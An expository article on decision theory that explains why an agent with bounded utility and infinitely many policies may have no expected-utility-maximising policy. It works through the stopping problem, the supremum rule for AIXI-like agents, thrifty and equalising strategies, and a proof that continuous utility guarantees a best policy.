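# When no policy maximises expected utility: infinite sets of policies and bounded utility

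## Why a bounded utility function can lack a best policy

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It represents an agent's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an option with a 1/2 chance of utility 0.9 and a 1/2 chance of utility 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option.

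The advice to choose the option with the highest expected utility presupposes that such an option exists. When an agent has infinitely many options, there may be none, because for each option there is another with a higher expected utility. This can happen even when utility is bounded, meaning that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers such as 0 and 1. Orthodox decision theorists assume that utilities are real numbers and bounded, according to *Surreal Decisions* (2021), a paper on infinite values. The bound avoids many of the other problems that infinity causes in decision theory.

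### Policies, suprema and maxima

The problem matters most for agents that act repeatedly. At each step, such an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history at a given step is the sequence of actions and observations up to that step. A policy specifies an action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history, including histories that never occur. Given the probability of each observation after each history and action, a policy determines the probability of every possible course of events. Each policy therefore has an expected utility, and an agent can choose its behaviour for a whole lifetime by choosing one policy from a set.

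The set of policies is often very large. An agent with two actions, ten steps and nothing to observe may have to act after any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories, including the empty history at the start. A deterministic policy chooses one of the two actions after each history, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such policies, but they produce only 1,024 different sequences of actions. If there is no last step, the agent has infinitely many policies.

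The maximum of a set of numbers is its largest member. The supremum is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and it may not belong to the set. For the set containing 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9, both are 0.9. The set of all numbers below 1 has the supremum 1 but no maximum, because the number halfway between any member and 1 is larger than that member and also in the set.

Both notions appear in the usual definition of an optimal policy. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012), a paper on planning under uncertainty, defines the optimal value of a state as the supremum of the expected utilities of all policies. A policy is optimal only if its expected utility equals that value for every starting state. So there can be an optimal value without an optimal policy. "Best policy" here means a policy whose expected utility equals the supremum.

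### The stopping problem

In the following example, utility is bounded but no policy is best. At each step an agent either waits or stops. Its utility is 1 − 1/n if it first stops at step n, and 0 if it never stops.

The example comes from a December 2012 post by Alex Mennen about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and acts to maximise its expected reward. Mennen wanted to replace the rewards with a utility function, and ran into the stopping problem when allowing the agent an infinite lifetime. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) pursue the same generalisation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and warn of the same problem.

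The environment is deterministic, so the expected utility of a policy that does not randomise is the utility of its outcome. Nothing the agent does after stopping matters, so the only such policies to compare are "stop at step n", for each whole number n, and "never stop".

| Policy | Expected utility | Distance below 1 | Gain from stopping one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
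| Stop at step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| Stop at step 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.009 |
| Stop at step 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | none |

The supremum of these values is 1. No policy has a value above 1, and no smaller number is an upper bound, because for any ε > 0, an agent that stops at a step later than 1/ε gets more than 1 − ε. For example, if ε = 0.001, an agent that stops at step 1,001 gets more than 0.999.

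However, no policy reaches 1. Stopping at step n falls short by 1/n, and never stopping falls short by 1. Any policy that stops can be improved by stopping one step later. Stopping at step n + 1 instead of step n gains 1/(n(n + 1)), which shrinks quickly as n grows but is always positive.

Randomising does not help. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, an introduction to the mathematics of such problems, allows the agent to stop at each stage with some probability, and values the resulting rule by averaging over the times at which it might stop, "never" included. Write ψₙ for the probability that the agent stops at step n and ψ∞ for the probability that it never stops. In the stopping problem the expected utility is then

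ψ₁(1 − 1/1) + ψ₂(1 − 1/2) + ψ₃(1 − 1/3) + … + ψ∞ · 0.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 minus ψ∞ minus the sum of the terms ψₙ/n. At least one of the probabilities is above zero, so the amount subtracted is positive and the total is below 1.

Suppose the agent stops with the same probability p at every step. Its expected utility is 1 − (p/(1 − p)) · ln(1/p), which is about 0.31 for p = 1/2, 0.953 for p = 0.01, and 0.993 for p = 0.001. (With p = 0.01 the agent stops on average at step 100, yet does worse than an agent that stops at step 100 for certain, because stopping early loses more utility than stopping late gains.) Lowering p always raises expected utility as long as p stays above 0, but at p = 0 the agent never stops and its utility is 0.

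Each policy is still easy to assess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes policy evaluation, which estimates the return of a given policy, from policy optimization, which finds the policy with the highest return. Evaluating "stop at step n" takes one subtraction, but the optimization problem has no solution, regardless of computing power.

This matters for the theory of AIXI because Wyeth and Hutter define their agent by the policy that maximises expected utility. If no policy does, no agent meets the definition. They therefore have to show that such a policy exists for the utility functions they allow.

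Their version of the example also depends on the absence of discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.9, stopping at steps 3, 4 and 5 would be worth about 0.486, 0.492 and 0.472, and step 4 would be the best time to stop. But this kind of discounting changes what the agent wants, so an agent that cares only about the size of the reward still has no best time to stop.

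### What a finite set guarantees and a bound does not

A finite set of policies always contains at least one that maximises expected utility. An agent can find one by comparing two policies, keeping the one with higher expected utility (either one, if they tie), and comparing that with each remaining policy in turn. After the last comparison, no other policy has higher expected utility than the one the agent has kept. This argument fails for an infinite set because there is no last comparison.

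A best policy exists whenever the agent has a deadline. If the agent can stop only at one of the first 100 steps, the best policy is to stop at step 100, which is worth 0.99. If the deadline is step 1,000, the best policy is to stop at step 1,000, which is worth 0.999. Each extension of the deadline replaces the best policy with a later one. As the deadline recedes, these policies approach never stopping, which is worth 0, so their limit is not a best policy for the problem without a deadline.

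If utility is bounded between 0 and 1, every policy's expected utility also lies between 0 and 1, because it is an average of numbers in that range. The real numbers are complete, which means that any non-empty set of them with an upper bound has a least upper bound, or supremum. The expected utilities therefore have a supremum, but completeness does not guarantee that any policy's expected utility equals it.

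A bound is not necessary for a best policy either. If stopping at step n gave utility −n and never stopping gave −1,000, utility would have no lower bound, but stopping at step 1 would still be best. Whether a best policy exists depends on whether an infinite sequence of better and better policies approaches some further policy, and on how much utility that policy gives.

### A missing limit and a drop at the limit

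A best policy can fail to exist in two ways, which call for different remedies. The simpler one appears in a game with a single move. The agent names any positive whole number n and receives utility 1 − 1/n. Naming 10 gives 0.9, naming 100 gives 0.99, and the next number up is always better. The supremum is again 1, but no option attains it, because the game does not include the limiting option, which would have to lie beyond all the whole numbers.

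The policies "stop at step 10", "stop at step 100" and "stop at step 1,000" agree with the policy of never stopping for 9, 99 and 999 steps, and choosing a later stopping step makes the agreement as long as one likes. In that sense, the sequence converges to never stopping, which is also a policy available to the agent. But the utilities of the policies in the sequence climb towards 1, while the utility of never stopping is 0.

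Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity". They describe an infinite sequence of choices, each apparently backed by plausible principles, that converges to a "limit choice" worth much less than the limit of the utilities in the sequence. Even a small drop can leave the agent without a best policy. If never stopping were worth 0.999, stopping at step 1,001 would still beat it, and stopping at step 1,002 would beat that. Never stopping would be a best policy only if it were worth at least 1.

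The rewards for stopping do not determine the value of never stopping, and *Optimal Stopping and Applications* lists that value separately in its general statement of a stopping problem. In one of its examples, the agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and can stop at any time to receive the proportion of heads so far. An agent that never stops receives 1/2, the number to which the proportion almost surely converges, so the reward does not drop at the limit. In other cases, a value of 0 is natural. For example, an asset may gain value for as long as its owner holds it but bring nothing to an owner who never sells.

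If the number-naming game also had an option called "infinity" with a payoff of 1, that option would be the best. If its payoff were 0, the game would have the same list of values as the stopping problem. Forbidding the agent to wait forever in the stopping problem keeps it from ending up with 0, but still leaves it without a best policy, because the remaining policies have exactly the values of the original number-naming game and each has a better one.

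They also differ in how an agent can go wrong. Whoever names a number gets the payoff for that number, and can complain only that a larger one would have paid slightly more. In the stopping problem, an agent can wait at every step because stopping later would be better, and so end up with as little as if it had stopped at once. (If a player of the number-naming game could put off answering forever and receive nothing, that game would contain the same trap.)

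A drop at the limit can also occur when transitions are random. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008), a paper on decisions over long horizons, gives an example with three states. The agent starts in state a, where the payoff is 0 per step. The payoff per step is 1 in state b and −1 in state c, and an agent that enters either state stays there forever. At each step in state a, the agent picks a number α between 0 and 1/2, then moves to b with probability α, to c with probability α², and otherwise stays in a.

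A small α makes the good state far more likely than the bad one. If the agent uses the same positive α at every step, it will almost surely leave a, and its chance of landing in b is α/(α + α²), or 1/(1 + α). Its expected long-run average payoff is then (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is about 0.82 for α = 0.1 and about 0.98 for α = 0.01. The supremum is 1, but no policy reaches it. To get to b, the agent must at some point choose a positive α, which creates a positive chance of receiving −1 forever. If it always chooses α = 0, it avoids c but stays in a and receives 0.

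In this case, the long-run payoff rises towards 1 as α shrinks towards 0, but falls to 0 at α = 0. Since α = 0 is permitted, the set of policies is not missing its limit. The case shows that the difficulty in the stopping problem does not arise from using a simple agent that can only wait or stop.

### How unbounded utility differs

Without a bound on utility, the problem can arise earlier, because a single gamble can have infinite expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, the classic example, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an encyclopedia article, gives the expected winnings as 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If utility is proportional to money, the game's expected utility is infinite too. Doubling every prize produces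 a gamble that pays more however the coin falls, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities does not rank it above the original.

Randomising also works differently when utility is bounded. Suppose first that utility is unbounded, and the agent can name any whole number n and receive n units of utility. Every number it could name has a finite value, but if it names 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. In the bounded game, no randomised choice has an expected utility that reaches the supremum.

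De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considered an agent like AIXI that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable positive lower bound on those probabilities, and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. If that utility is computable and unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, because in some sequence of environments the utilities are infinitely often large enough to outweigh the shrinking probabilities.

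De Blanc suggested that the simplest solution may be to use a bounded utility function, since this guarantees convergence. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), had concluded for a related setting that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Convergence gives every policy a definite finite value, so the agent can rank any two policies. In the stopping problem, we can state every policy's value exactly, but for every policy there is still a better one.

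### Four responses

An agent could follow the supremum rule, which selects at each step the action whose continuations have the highest supremum of expected utility, though in the stopping problem this means waiting forever. Whoever specifies the agent's utility function could require it to be continuous, so that as histories agree with a given infinite history for longer and longer, their utilities approach its utility. A third response is to remove policies from the set or add others until one of them is best. Finally, the agent could adopt and keep to an ε-optimal policy, whose expected utility is less than some chosen ε below the supremum. This will satisfy those who doubt that rationality requires a best option.

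## Taking at each step the action with the highest supremum

An agent whose life has a last step can plan backwards. At the last step it takes the action with the highest expected utility given its history. At the step before, it knows how it will respond to each possible observation, so it can calculate each action's expected utility and take the best one, and so on back to the first step. Hutter's formula for AIXI with a finite lifetime has this form, alternating a maximum over actions with an average over observations until the last step.

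An agent without a last step cannot plan by working backwards from one. Hutter instead lets the agent plan at each step as if its life will end at some much later step. This does not help in the stopping problem. Suppose the agent always looks 1,000 steps ahead. At step 1 its best plan is to stop at step 1,001, which has the highest reward of the steps it considers. At step 2 it also considers step 1,002, so it plans to stop then. It keeps postponing in this way and never stops.

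Mennen instead objected that a truncated plan leaves out every action after the cut-off, although utility should depend on everything that happens. Mennen therefore removed the cut-off and replaced the maximum over policies with a supremum.

### The rule and the case for it

For a history h and an action a, let W(h, a) be the supremum of the expected utilities, given h, of all policies that take action a at h. The supremum rule is then:

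after history h, take an action a for which W(h, a) is highest.

For each action, the agent calculates how much expected utility it could still approach after taking that action. It takes the action with the highest value, receives an observation, and repeats the process.

Mennen wrote the rule for an agent like AIXI. In slightly simplified notation, the next action is

arg max over a of [ sup over p of Σ U(q, y) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) ].

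Here p ranges over the policies that fit the agent's actions so far and take action a next. The sum runs over the programs q that would have produced the agent's observations so far. U(q, y) is the utility of running program q with y, the infinite sequence of actions that results from p, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so shorter programs count for more. (To get a true expected utility one would divide by the total weight of the remaining programs, but this is the same number for every action and does not affect the choice.)

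An advantage of the rule is that it does not need a best policy, since W(h, a) is a definite number whether or not any policy reaches it. If the agent has finitely many actions, at least one has the highest W(h, a), so the agent can always apply the rule, even when no policy is best. If the agent also has a deadline and finitely many observations, every supremum is a maximum, and the rule reduces to planning backwards from the deadline.

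The rule also never gives up an opportunity. Let W(h), the attainable value, be the supremum of expected utility over all policies after history h. With finitely many actions, no policy's expected utility at h can exceed the largest of the numbers W(h, a), so the largest equals W(h). An agent that follows the rule therefore expects to be able to approach as much utility after each step as before it, which seems to be all one could ask of a single step.

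When there are infinitely many actions, none may have the highest supremum, and then the rule can't be followed. *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) gives an example with three states: a goal, ruin and a starting state. In the starting state, the gambler picks any probability p below 1, then reaches the goal with probability p and is otherwise ruined forever. Each choice has a supremum of p, and there is no highest p below 1. This is the number-naming game again, with chances of success in place of payoffs. The rule does apply to the stopping problem, because it has only two actions.

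### The agent that waits forever

Suppose the agent has reached step k of the stopping problem without stopping. If it stops now, its utility is 1 − 1/k. If it waits, it can still stop at a later step, with a utility as close to 1 as it likes, so the supremum for waiting is 1. This is higher than 1 − 1/k at every step, so the agent waits forever and receives 0, the lowest utility in the problem. It could have had 0.99 by stopping at step 100.

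At step 100 the agent prefers waiting because stopping yields 0.99, while the supremum for waiting is 1. That supremum comes from policies such as stopping at step 10,000 or at step 1,000,000, but the agent will not carry out any of them. At step 10,000 it will pass up 0.9999 because the supremum for waiting is still 1. The value assigned to waiting is therefore based on plans that the agent will later abandon by following the same rule.

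The three-state problem from *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* has the same outcome. The agent picks a number α, then moves to the good state with probability α and to the bad one with probability α². The attainable value is 1 in the starting and good states and −1 in the bad one, so choosing α leaves an expected attainable value of 1 − 2α², which is highest at α = 0. An agent that follows the rule therefore always chooses 0 and never leaves the starting state, where it receives nothing.

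In another of Hill's examples, the good policies are quite complicated. The gambler wants to visit a goal infinitely often, and returns to a middle state after each visit. There the gambler can either stay put or pick a whole number n. Picking n moves the gambler to the goal with probability 1/2ⁿ and into permanent ruin with probability 1/3ⁿ; otherwise the gambler stays in the middle state. Using the same n forever eventually leads to ruin. But a gambler who uses each n for about 2ⁿ steps before moving on to n + 1 has a good chance of visiting the goal during each stretch, and a chance of ruin of at most (2/3)ⁿ. Starting at n = 20 keeps the total chance of ruin below 0.001, and starting later makes it even smaller.

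The attainable value in the middle state is therefore 1. Picking n reduces it by 1/3ⁿ, while staying put does not reduce it. So a gambler who follows the supremum rule stays put forever, which is worthless. Hill observes that every good strategy must use gambles closer and closer to staying put, and that the limits of good strategies are not good.

### Ties when a best policy exists

An agent can follow the rule and end up with nothing even when there is a best policy. So a defender of the rule can't excuse all its failures by saying that no policy is best and every rule must fall short of the supremum, as in the problems above.

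If stopping at step 5 gives a utility of exactly 1 instead of 0.8, and the rest of the stopping problem is unchanged, the best policy is to stop at step 5. The agent faces the following comparisons.

| Step | Utility of stopping now | Supremum after waiting | Does any policy reach that supremum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes, by stopping at step 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6 | about 0.83 | 1 | No |

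For the first four steps the agent waits, as it should. At step 5 stopping and waiting both have a supremum of 1, so the rule permits either. If the agent stops, it gets 1, but if it waits, it faces the original problem again from step 6, waits forever and gets 0.

The two actions tie because a supremum is the same number whether a policy reaches it or only approaches it. Breaking ties in favour of an action whose supremum some policy reaches would make the agent stop at step 5, but in other problems the agent could still wait forever. Suppose stopping at any step gives a utility of 1, and never stopping still gives 0. An agent that waits can get 1 by stopping at the next step, so some policy reaches the supremum after either action and the tie remains. The agent could therefore wait forever and receive 0, even though every policy that is sure to stop is best.

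Breaking ties in favour of stopping works in both of these problems because stopping is final, so the agent gets exactly the utility that the rule assigned to stopping. Breaking ties this way doesn't help in the original stopping problem, where ties never occur. Most decision problems also have no final action to favour, because every action leaves the agent with more choices to make.

### Thrifty and equalising strategies

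Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage had already described the missing condition in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), a book about gamblers who choose their bets one at a time. They showed that a strategy, their word for a policy, is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalising. In *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972), Sudderth restated the result within standard probability theory, which allowed a larger class of payoffs. Karatzas and Sudderth write in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2010) that the result holds "in great generality".

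The stopping problem assigns a utility to a whole infinite history, so it needs a version of the result that does not assume utility is a sum of rewards. Groenewegen (1981) proves one in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*. Let V(h, π) be the expected utility of policy π given history h, and let W(h) be the attainable value, as before. The two properties are as follows.

- A policy is thrifty if, at each step, the expected attainable value after the step equals the attainable value before it.
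- A policy is equalising if the expected difference between W(h) and V(h, π), where h is the history after t steps, tends to 0 as t grows.

*Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes a thrifty policy as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". Groenewegen calls this property "conserving", and notes that in some earlier papers "thrifty" also requires that stopping conserve value. An equalising policy eventually collects almost all the value still available.

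One of Hill's examples, a game called red-and-black, shows both properties. A gambler wants to reach $3. At each step the gambler may bet any whole number of dollars from zero up to the current fortune, and either wins or loses that amount. If the chance of winning each bet is 0.4, the best possible chance of reaching $3 is about 0.21 from $1 and about 0.53 from $2.

A gambler with $2 who bets both dollars has a 0.4 chance of success and is otherwise ruined. This bet is not thrifty, because it lowers the attainable value from about 0.53 to 0.4. Betting $1 is thrifty, because the gambler either reaches the goal or still has $1, and 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.21 is about 0.53. Betting nothing is also thrifty, because it leaves the gambler's prospects unchanged. But a gambler who bets nothing forever never reaches $3. This strategy is not equalising, because the attainable value stays at 0.53 while the actual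 chance of success is 0. Betting $1 every time is both thrifty and equalising, and is optimal.

The proof of the general result is short. Fix a policy, let V be its expected utility at the start, and let Wₜ be the expected attainable value after t steps of following it. No step can raise the expected attainable value, so W₀ ≥ W₁ ≥ W₂ and so on. None of these numbers can be below V, because the agent can always attain at least what its own policy gives. The amount by which the policy falls short of the supremum is therefore

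W₀ − V = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + lim (Wₜ − V).

The policy is best exactly when the left side is 0. Since no term on the right is negative, this happens exactly when every term on the right is 0. The bracketed terms are all 0 when the policy is thrifty, and the limit is 0 when the policy is equalising.

The equation divides the shortfall of any policy into what the agent loses at particular steps and what it loses only in the limit. In the original stopping problem, where W₀ = 1, this gives:

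| Policy | Lost at particular steps | Lost in the limit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stop at step 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stop with probability 1/2 at every step | about 0.69 | 0 | about 0.31 |
| Stop at step 10 with probability 1/2, otherwise never | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Never stopping is thrifty, since waiting never reduces the attainable value: after any number of steps, the agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes. But it is not equalising, because the attainable value stays at 1 while the agent receives 0. Every policy that is sure to stop is equalising, since the attainable value after stopping is what the agent has received. Such a policy is not thrifty, because stopping at step n reduces the attainable value from 1 to 1 − 1/n. No policy has both properties, as the theorem implies when no policy is best.

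An agent that follows the supremum rule with finitely many actions is always thrifty, because the rule selects actions that preserve the attainable value. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent is equalising. The tie at step 5 in the altered problem arises because "stop at step 5" and "never stop" are both thrifty, so the rule permits both, although only "stop at step 5" is equalising.

Waiting forever is therefore a mistake that cannot be traced to any single step, since at every step the agent has not yet lost any attainable value. To get more than 0 in the stopping problem, an agent must at some step break the rule and accept a sure loss of attainable value. Stopping at step n loses 1/n, so the agent can choose how small the loss will be. Sudderth also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a strategy to be ε-optimal, a question that Dubins and Savage had not considered.

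### When thrift is enough

If every policy in a problem is equalising, the optimal policies are exactly the thrifty ones, and an agent can safely follow the supremum rule. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) is about games in which one player controls a random process and the other decides when it ends. Every control strategy in these games is equalising, so a thrifty one is optimal.

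Deadlines have this effect because after the last step the agent can gain nothing more. Discounting also has it when rewards are bounded, because the value still attainable after step t then shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the agent cannot always have a large value ahead of it. At step 4 of the discounted stopping problem, stopping is worth about 0.492 and waiting has a supremum of about 0.472, so an agent that follows the rule stops. Never stopping is still worth 0, but the agent would now lose the 0.492 at particular steps, starting with about 0.02 at step 4, and the first of these losses would already violate the rule. Mennen proved that the rule also succeeds when utility is continuous.

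In other problems, whether thrift is enough for optimality depends on whether the agent can put things off indefinitely. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study agents that try to reach a target before they enter a forbidden region, such as an aircraft flying to its destination without a collision. They show that a policy is equalising exactly when the expected attainable value in cases still undecided after n steps tends to 0. If an aircraft could circle forever in safe airspace, it could keep its full chance of reaching its destination at every step without ever getting there. Their theorem that an optimal policy exists excludes this case by assuming that the process reaches either the target or the forbidden region in finite time.

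A reader of Mennen's post doubted that an agent would really wait forever, since chance would probably interrupt the waiting at some point. In the stopping problem, such accidents would make the rule work. Suppose that whenever the agent tries to wait, it has a probability of 0.001 of stopping by mistake. Always trying to wait then has an expected utility of about 0.993. No policy does better, because the agent will eventually stop by accident, and stopping later always yields more utility than stopping now.

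An agent that follows the rule gets 0.993 if it is slightly unreliable and 0 if it is perfectly reliable. This result depends on the rewards, however. Stopping by accident is harmless here because it is the only mistake the agent can make, and stopping late brings a high reward. Mennen replied with a case in which an agent that distrusts its later self has reason to stop early.

### Restricting the rule to computable policies

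The same reader also asked how a computable agent could consider uncomputable sequences of actions, which no program can produce, and whether a utility function has to be defined for them. An agent with two actions and no last step has uncountably many infinite sequences to choose from, but there are only countably many programs, so almost all of the sequences are uncomputable.

Mennen first suggested taking the supremum over computable policies only, so that the agent would never produce an uncomputable sequence of actions. Mennen then withdrew the suggestion, because an agent that considers only computable policies could still follow an uncomputable one. It takes the action with the highest supremum at each step and does not carry out any one of the policies it considers.

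For example, number all computer programs, and let the nth digit of a sequence be 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it does not. Alan Turing proved that no program can compute this sequence. Suppose the agent outputs one digit at each step, and its utility is 1 − 1/2ᵐ if it gets exactly m digits right before its first mistake, and 1 if it never makes a mistake. For any m, some program has the first m digits written into it, so there are computable policies with utilities as close to 1 as one likes, but none that reaches 1.

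Suppose the agent has output m correct digits. The correct next digit has a supremum of 1, even if only computable policies count, and the wrong one has a value of 1 − 1/2ᵐ. The agent therefore outputs the correct digit at every step. Each choice is the first move of some computable policy, but the whole sequence of choices is uncomputable. In this case the agent benefits, because it receives 1, more than any computable policy would give it.

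The utility function in this example is uncomputable, but a computable one can have the same effect. Stephen Kleene constructed a computable tree of finite sequences that has infinite branches, none of them computable. If an agent's utility is 1 − 1/2ᵐ when it leaves the tree after m steps and 1 when it never leaves, following the rule keeps it in the tree forever, on an uncomputable branch.

Another reader did not think it mattered whether the agent's actions were computable, because the environments that an agent like AIXI considers often produce uncomputable observations anyway, for example by generating them at random. The reader may be right about the actions, but the restriction still fails to do what Mennen first proposed it for.

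In the stopping problem, restricting the agent to computable policies changes nothing, because a short program can stop at any given step or never stop. Removing "never stop" from the set does not help either if the agent still follows the supremum rule. At each step, the policies that stop later have a supremum of 1, so the agent waits every time and never stops, even though its designer removed that policy.

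## Requiring the utility function to be continuous

Mennen's remedy for an agent that waits forever under the supremum rule was to keep the rule but require the utility function to be continuous. This means that when two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. On this view the stopping problem is badly posed, because its utility function drops from almost 1 to 0 at the single history in which the agent waits forever.

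Mennen called the condition "reasonable-seeming" and did not argue for it. One argument for it starts from the view that a utility function must be computable because an agent has to use it in its calculations. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes and criticises this view. Here, computable means that a program can read a description of the whole history bit by bit, print the utility to any desired accuracy, and halt. A program that halts has read only finitely many bits, so the unread bits cannot change the utility by more than the permitted error. A computable utility function is therefore continuous. In the stopping problem, a program could search each history for the step at which the agent stops. Only in the history where the agent never stops would it search forever and never print 0.

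### Convergence of histories and policies

A sequence of infinite histories converges to an infinite history h if, for every number k, all but finitely many of them agree with h for the first k steps. Utility is continuous if, whenever histories converge to h, their utilities converge to the utility of h. Similarly, a sequence of policies converges to a policy π if, after every finite history, all but finitely many of them choose the same action as π.

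Wyeth and Hutter define continuity by the range of utilities that are still possible after the first n steps of an infinite history. The utilities of all histories that begin with those n steps have a supremum and an infimum (the greatest number that none of them falls below). Utility is continuous at the original history if both numbers approach that history's utility as n grows. In the stopping problem, an agent that has waited n times can still end up with 0 or with a utility arbitrarily close to 1, so the range never narrows. Every other history contains a stop, which fixes the utility. The function is therefore continuous everywhere except at the history in which the agent waits forever.

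If the agent has finitely many actions and observations, continuity implies the stronger condition that, for every ε > 0, there is a step N after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than ε, whatever happened before. To see why, call a finite history open if the utilities of its continuations can still differ by more than ε, and suppose that there were open histories of every length. Every beginning of an open history is itself open, so the open histories form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each step. By Kőnig's lemma, such a tree contains an infinite branch. Along this branch the range of possible utilities never shrinks to ε, so utility is not continuous there.

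Continuity thus lets the agent come within ε of the supremum by planning only as far as step N and acting arbitrarily afterwards.

### Why a best policy exists

Suppose that utility is continuous and that the agent has finitely many actions and observations. We need only consider deterministic policies, because following a randomised policy amounts to picking a deterministic one at random. Its expected utility is therefore an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, and cannot exceed all of them.

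The proof first shows that the set of policies is compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. We number the finite histories and take any infinite sequence of policies. Because there are only finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies choose the same action after history 1, and they form the first batch. Infinitely many policies in the first batch choose the same action after history 2, and they form the second batch. We continue this way through all the histories. We then build a subsequence by picking one policy from the first batch, a later one from the second, a still later one from the third, and so on. After history n, every policy picked from the nth batch onward chooses the same action. The policy that chooses this action after each history is the limit of the subsequence.

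Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove the same fact using a distance between policies, which is e^(−T) for two policies that first differ at step T. There are only finitely many ways to act before any given step t, so finitely many policies approximate all the others to within e^(−t). And if the policies in a sequence get closer and closer to one another, the actions they eventually share define a limit. Together these two properties are equivalent to compactness.

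Whether a set of policies is compact depends on what counts as convergence, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out for policies that may use the whole history. If a sequence converged only when, from some point on, every policy in it agreed with the limit after every history, the policies "stop at step n" would have no limit, and the set would not be compact. A proof of this kind needs expected utility to be continuous and the set of policies to be compact, and a stricter notion of convergence makes continuity easier to satisfy but compactness harder.

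If the utility function is continuous, expected utility is also continuous as a function of the policy. To see this, let policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … converge to π. For any ε > 0, there is a step N after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. There are only finitely many histories shorter than N, so from some point in the sequence onwards, every policy chooses the same action as π after each of these histories. Every possible course of the first N steps then has the same probability under these policies as under π. Since later events change the utility by at most ε, the expected utilities of these policies differ from that of π by at most ε. This holds for every ε, so the expected utilities converge to that of π.

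Finally, by the definition of the supremum, some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach it. A subsequence converges to a policy whose expected utility is the limit of the expected utilities along the subsequence. That limit is the supremum, so this policy maximises expected utility.

The proof fails at a different step in each of the two opening examples. In the number-naming game, the agent has infinitely many actions, and the sequence of choices "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on has no convergent subsequence, so compactness fails. In the stopping problem, the set of policies is compact and the policies "stop at step n" converge, but their expected utilities do not converge to that of their limit. Lattimore and Hutter remark that without finite sets of actions and observations they would have to settle for ε-optimal policies. Infinite sets of actions are the main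 obstacle, because if there are countably many possible observations and utility is bounded, the proof can set aside observations with a tiny total probability and proceed as before.

A best policy may exist even when no program can carry one out. In the example with Kleene's tree, utility is continuous and even computable, but the best policies are those that stay in the tree forever, and no program can do this.

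### Mennen's theorem

The existence proof does not give the agent a way to find a best policy, but Mennen proved that the supremum rule finds one. In Mennen's formula, utility depends on the environment's program and the agent's actions, and the weights of the programs add up to at most 1. Mennen assumed that utility is bounded and required it to be continuous in the actions for each program separately.

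The proof uses two lemmas. According to Lemma 1, the policy that results from the supremum rule is the limit of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. The rule's first action has the highest supremum, so policies that begin with it can come arbitrarily close to the overall supremum. The same is true of the rule's action after each possible observation, and choices made after different observations do not restrict one another. So for each n there is a policy pₙ that takes the rule's actions after the first n sequences of observations (numbered with the shorter ones first) and whose expected utility is less than 1/n below the supremum. As n grows, pₙ agrees with the rule after more and more sequences, so these policies converge to the one the agent follows.

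Lemma 1 does not need continuity. In the stopping problem, pₙ can be "wait n times, then stop", which has a utility of 1 − 1/(n + 1). These policies converge to waiting forever, as the lemma implies.

Continuity is needed for Lemma 2, which states that the expected utilities of convergent policies converge to the expected utility of their limit. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that we want the difference in expected utility to be below 0.01. Against any one program, the converging policies take the same actions as the limit for longer and longer, so by continuity the utilities eventually differ by less than 0.005. How long this takes depends on the program, and there may be no point at which it has happened for all of them. But because the weights have a finite sum, the programs for which it has not yet happened eventually have a total weight below 0.005. These programs add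 less than 0.005 to the difference, and the others together add at most 0.005.

The expected utilities of the policies pₙ converge to the supremum by Lemma 1 and to the expected utility of the agent's own policy by Lemma 2. The agent's policy therefore attains the supremum, which proves the theorem.

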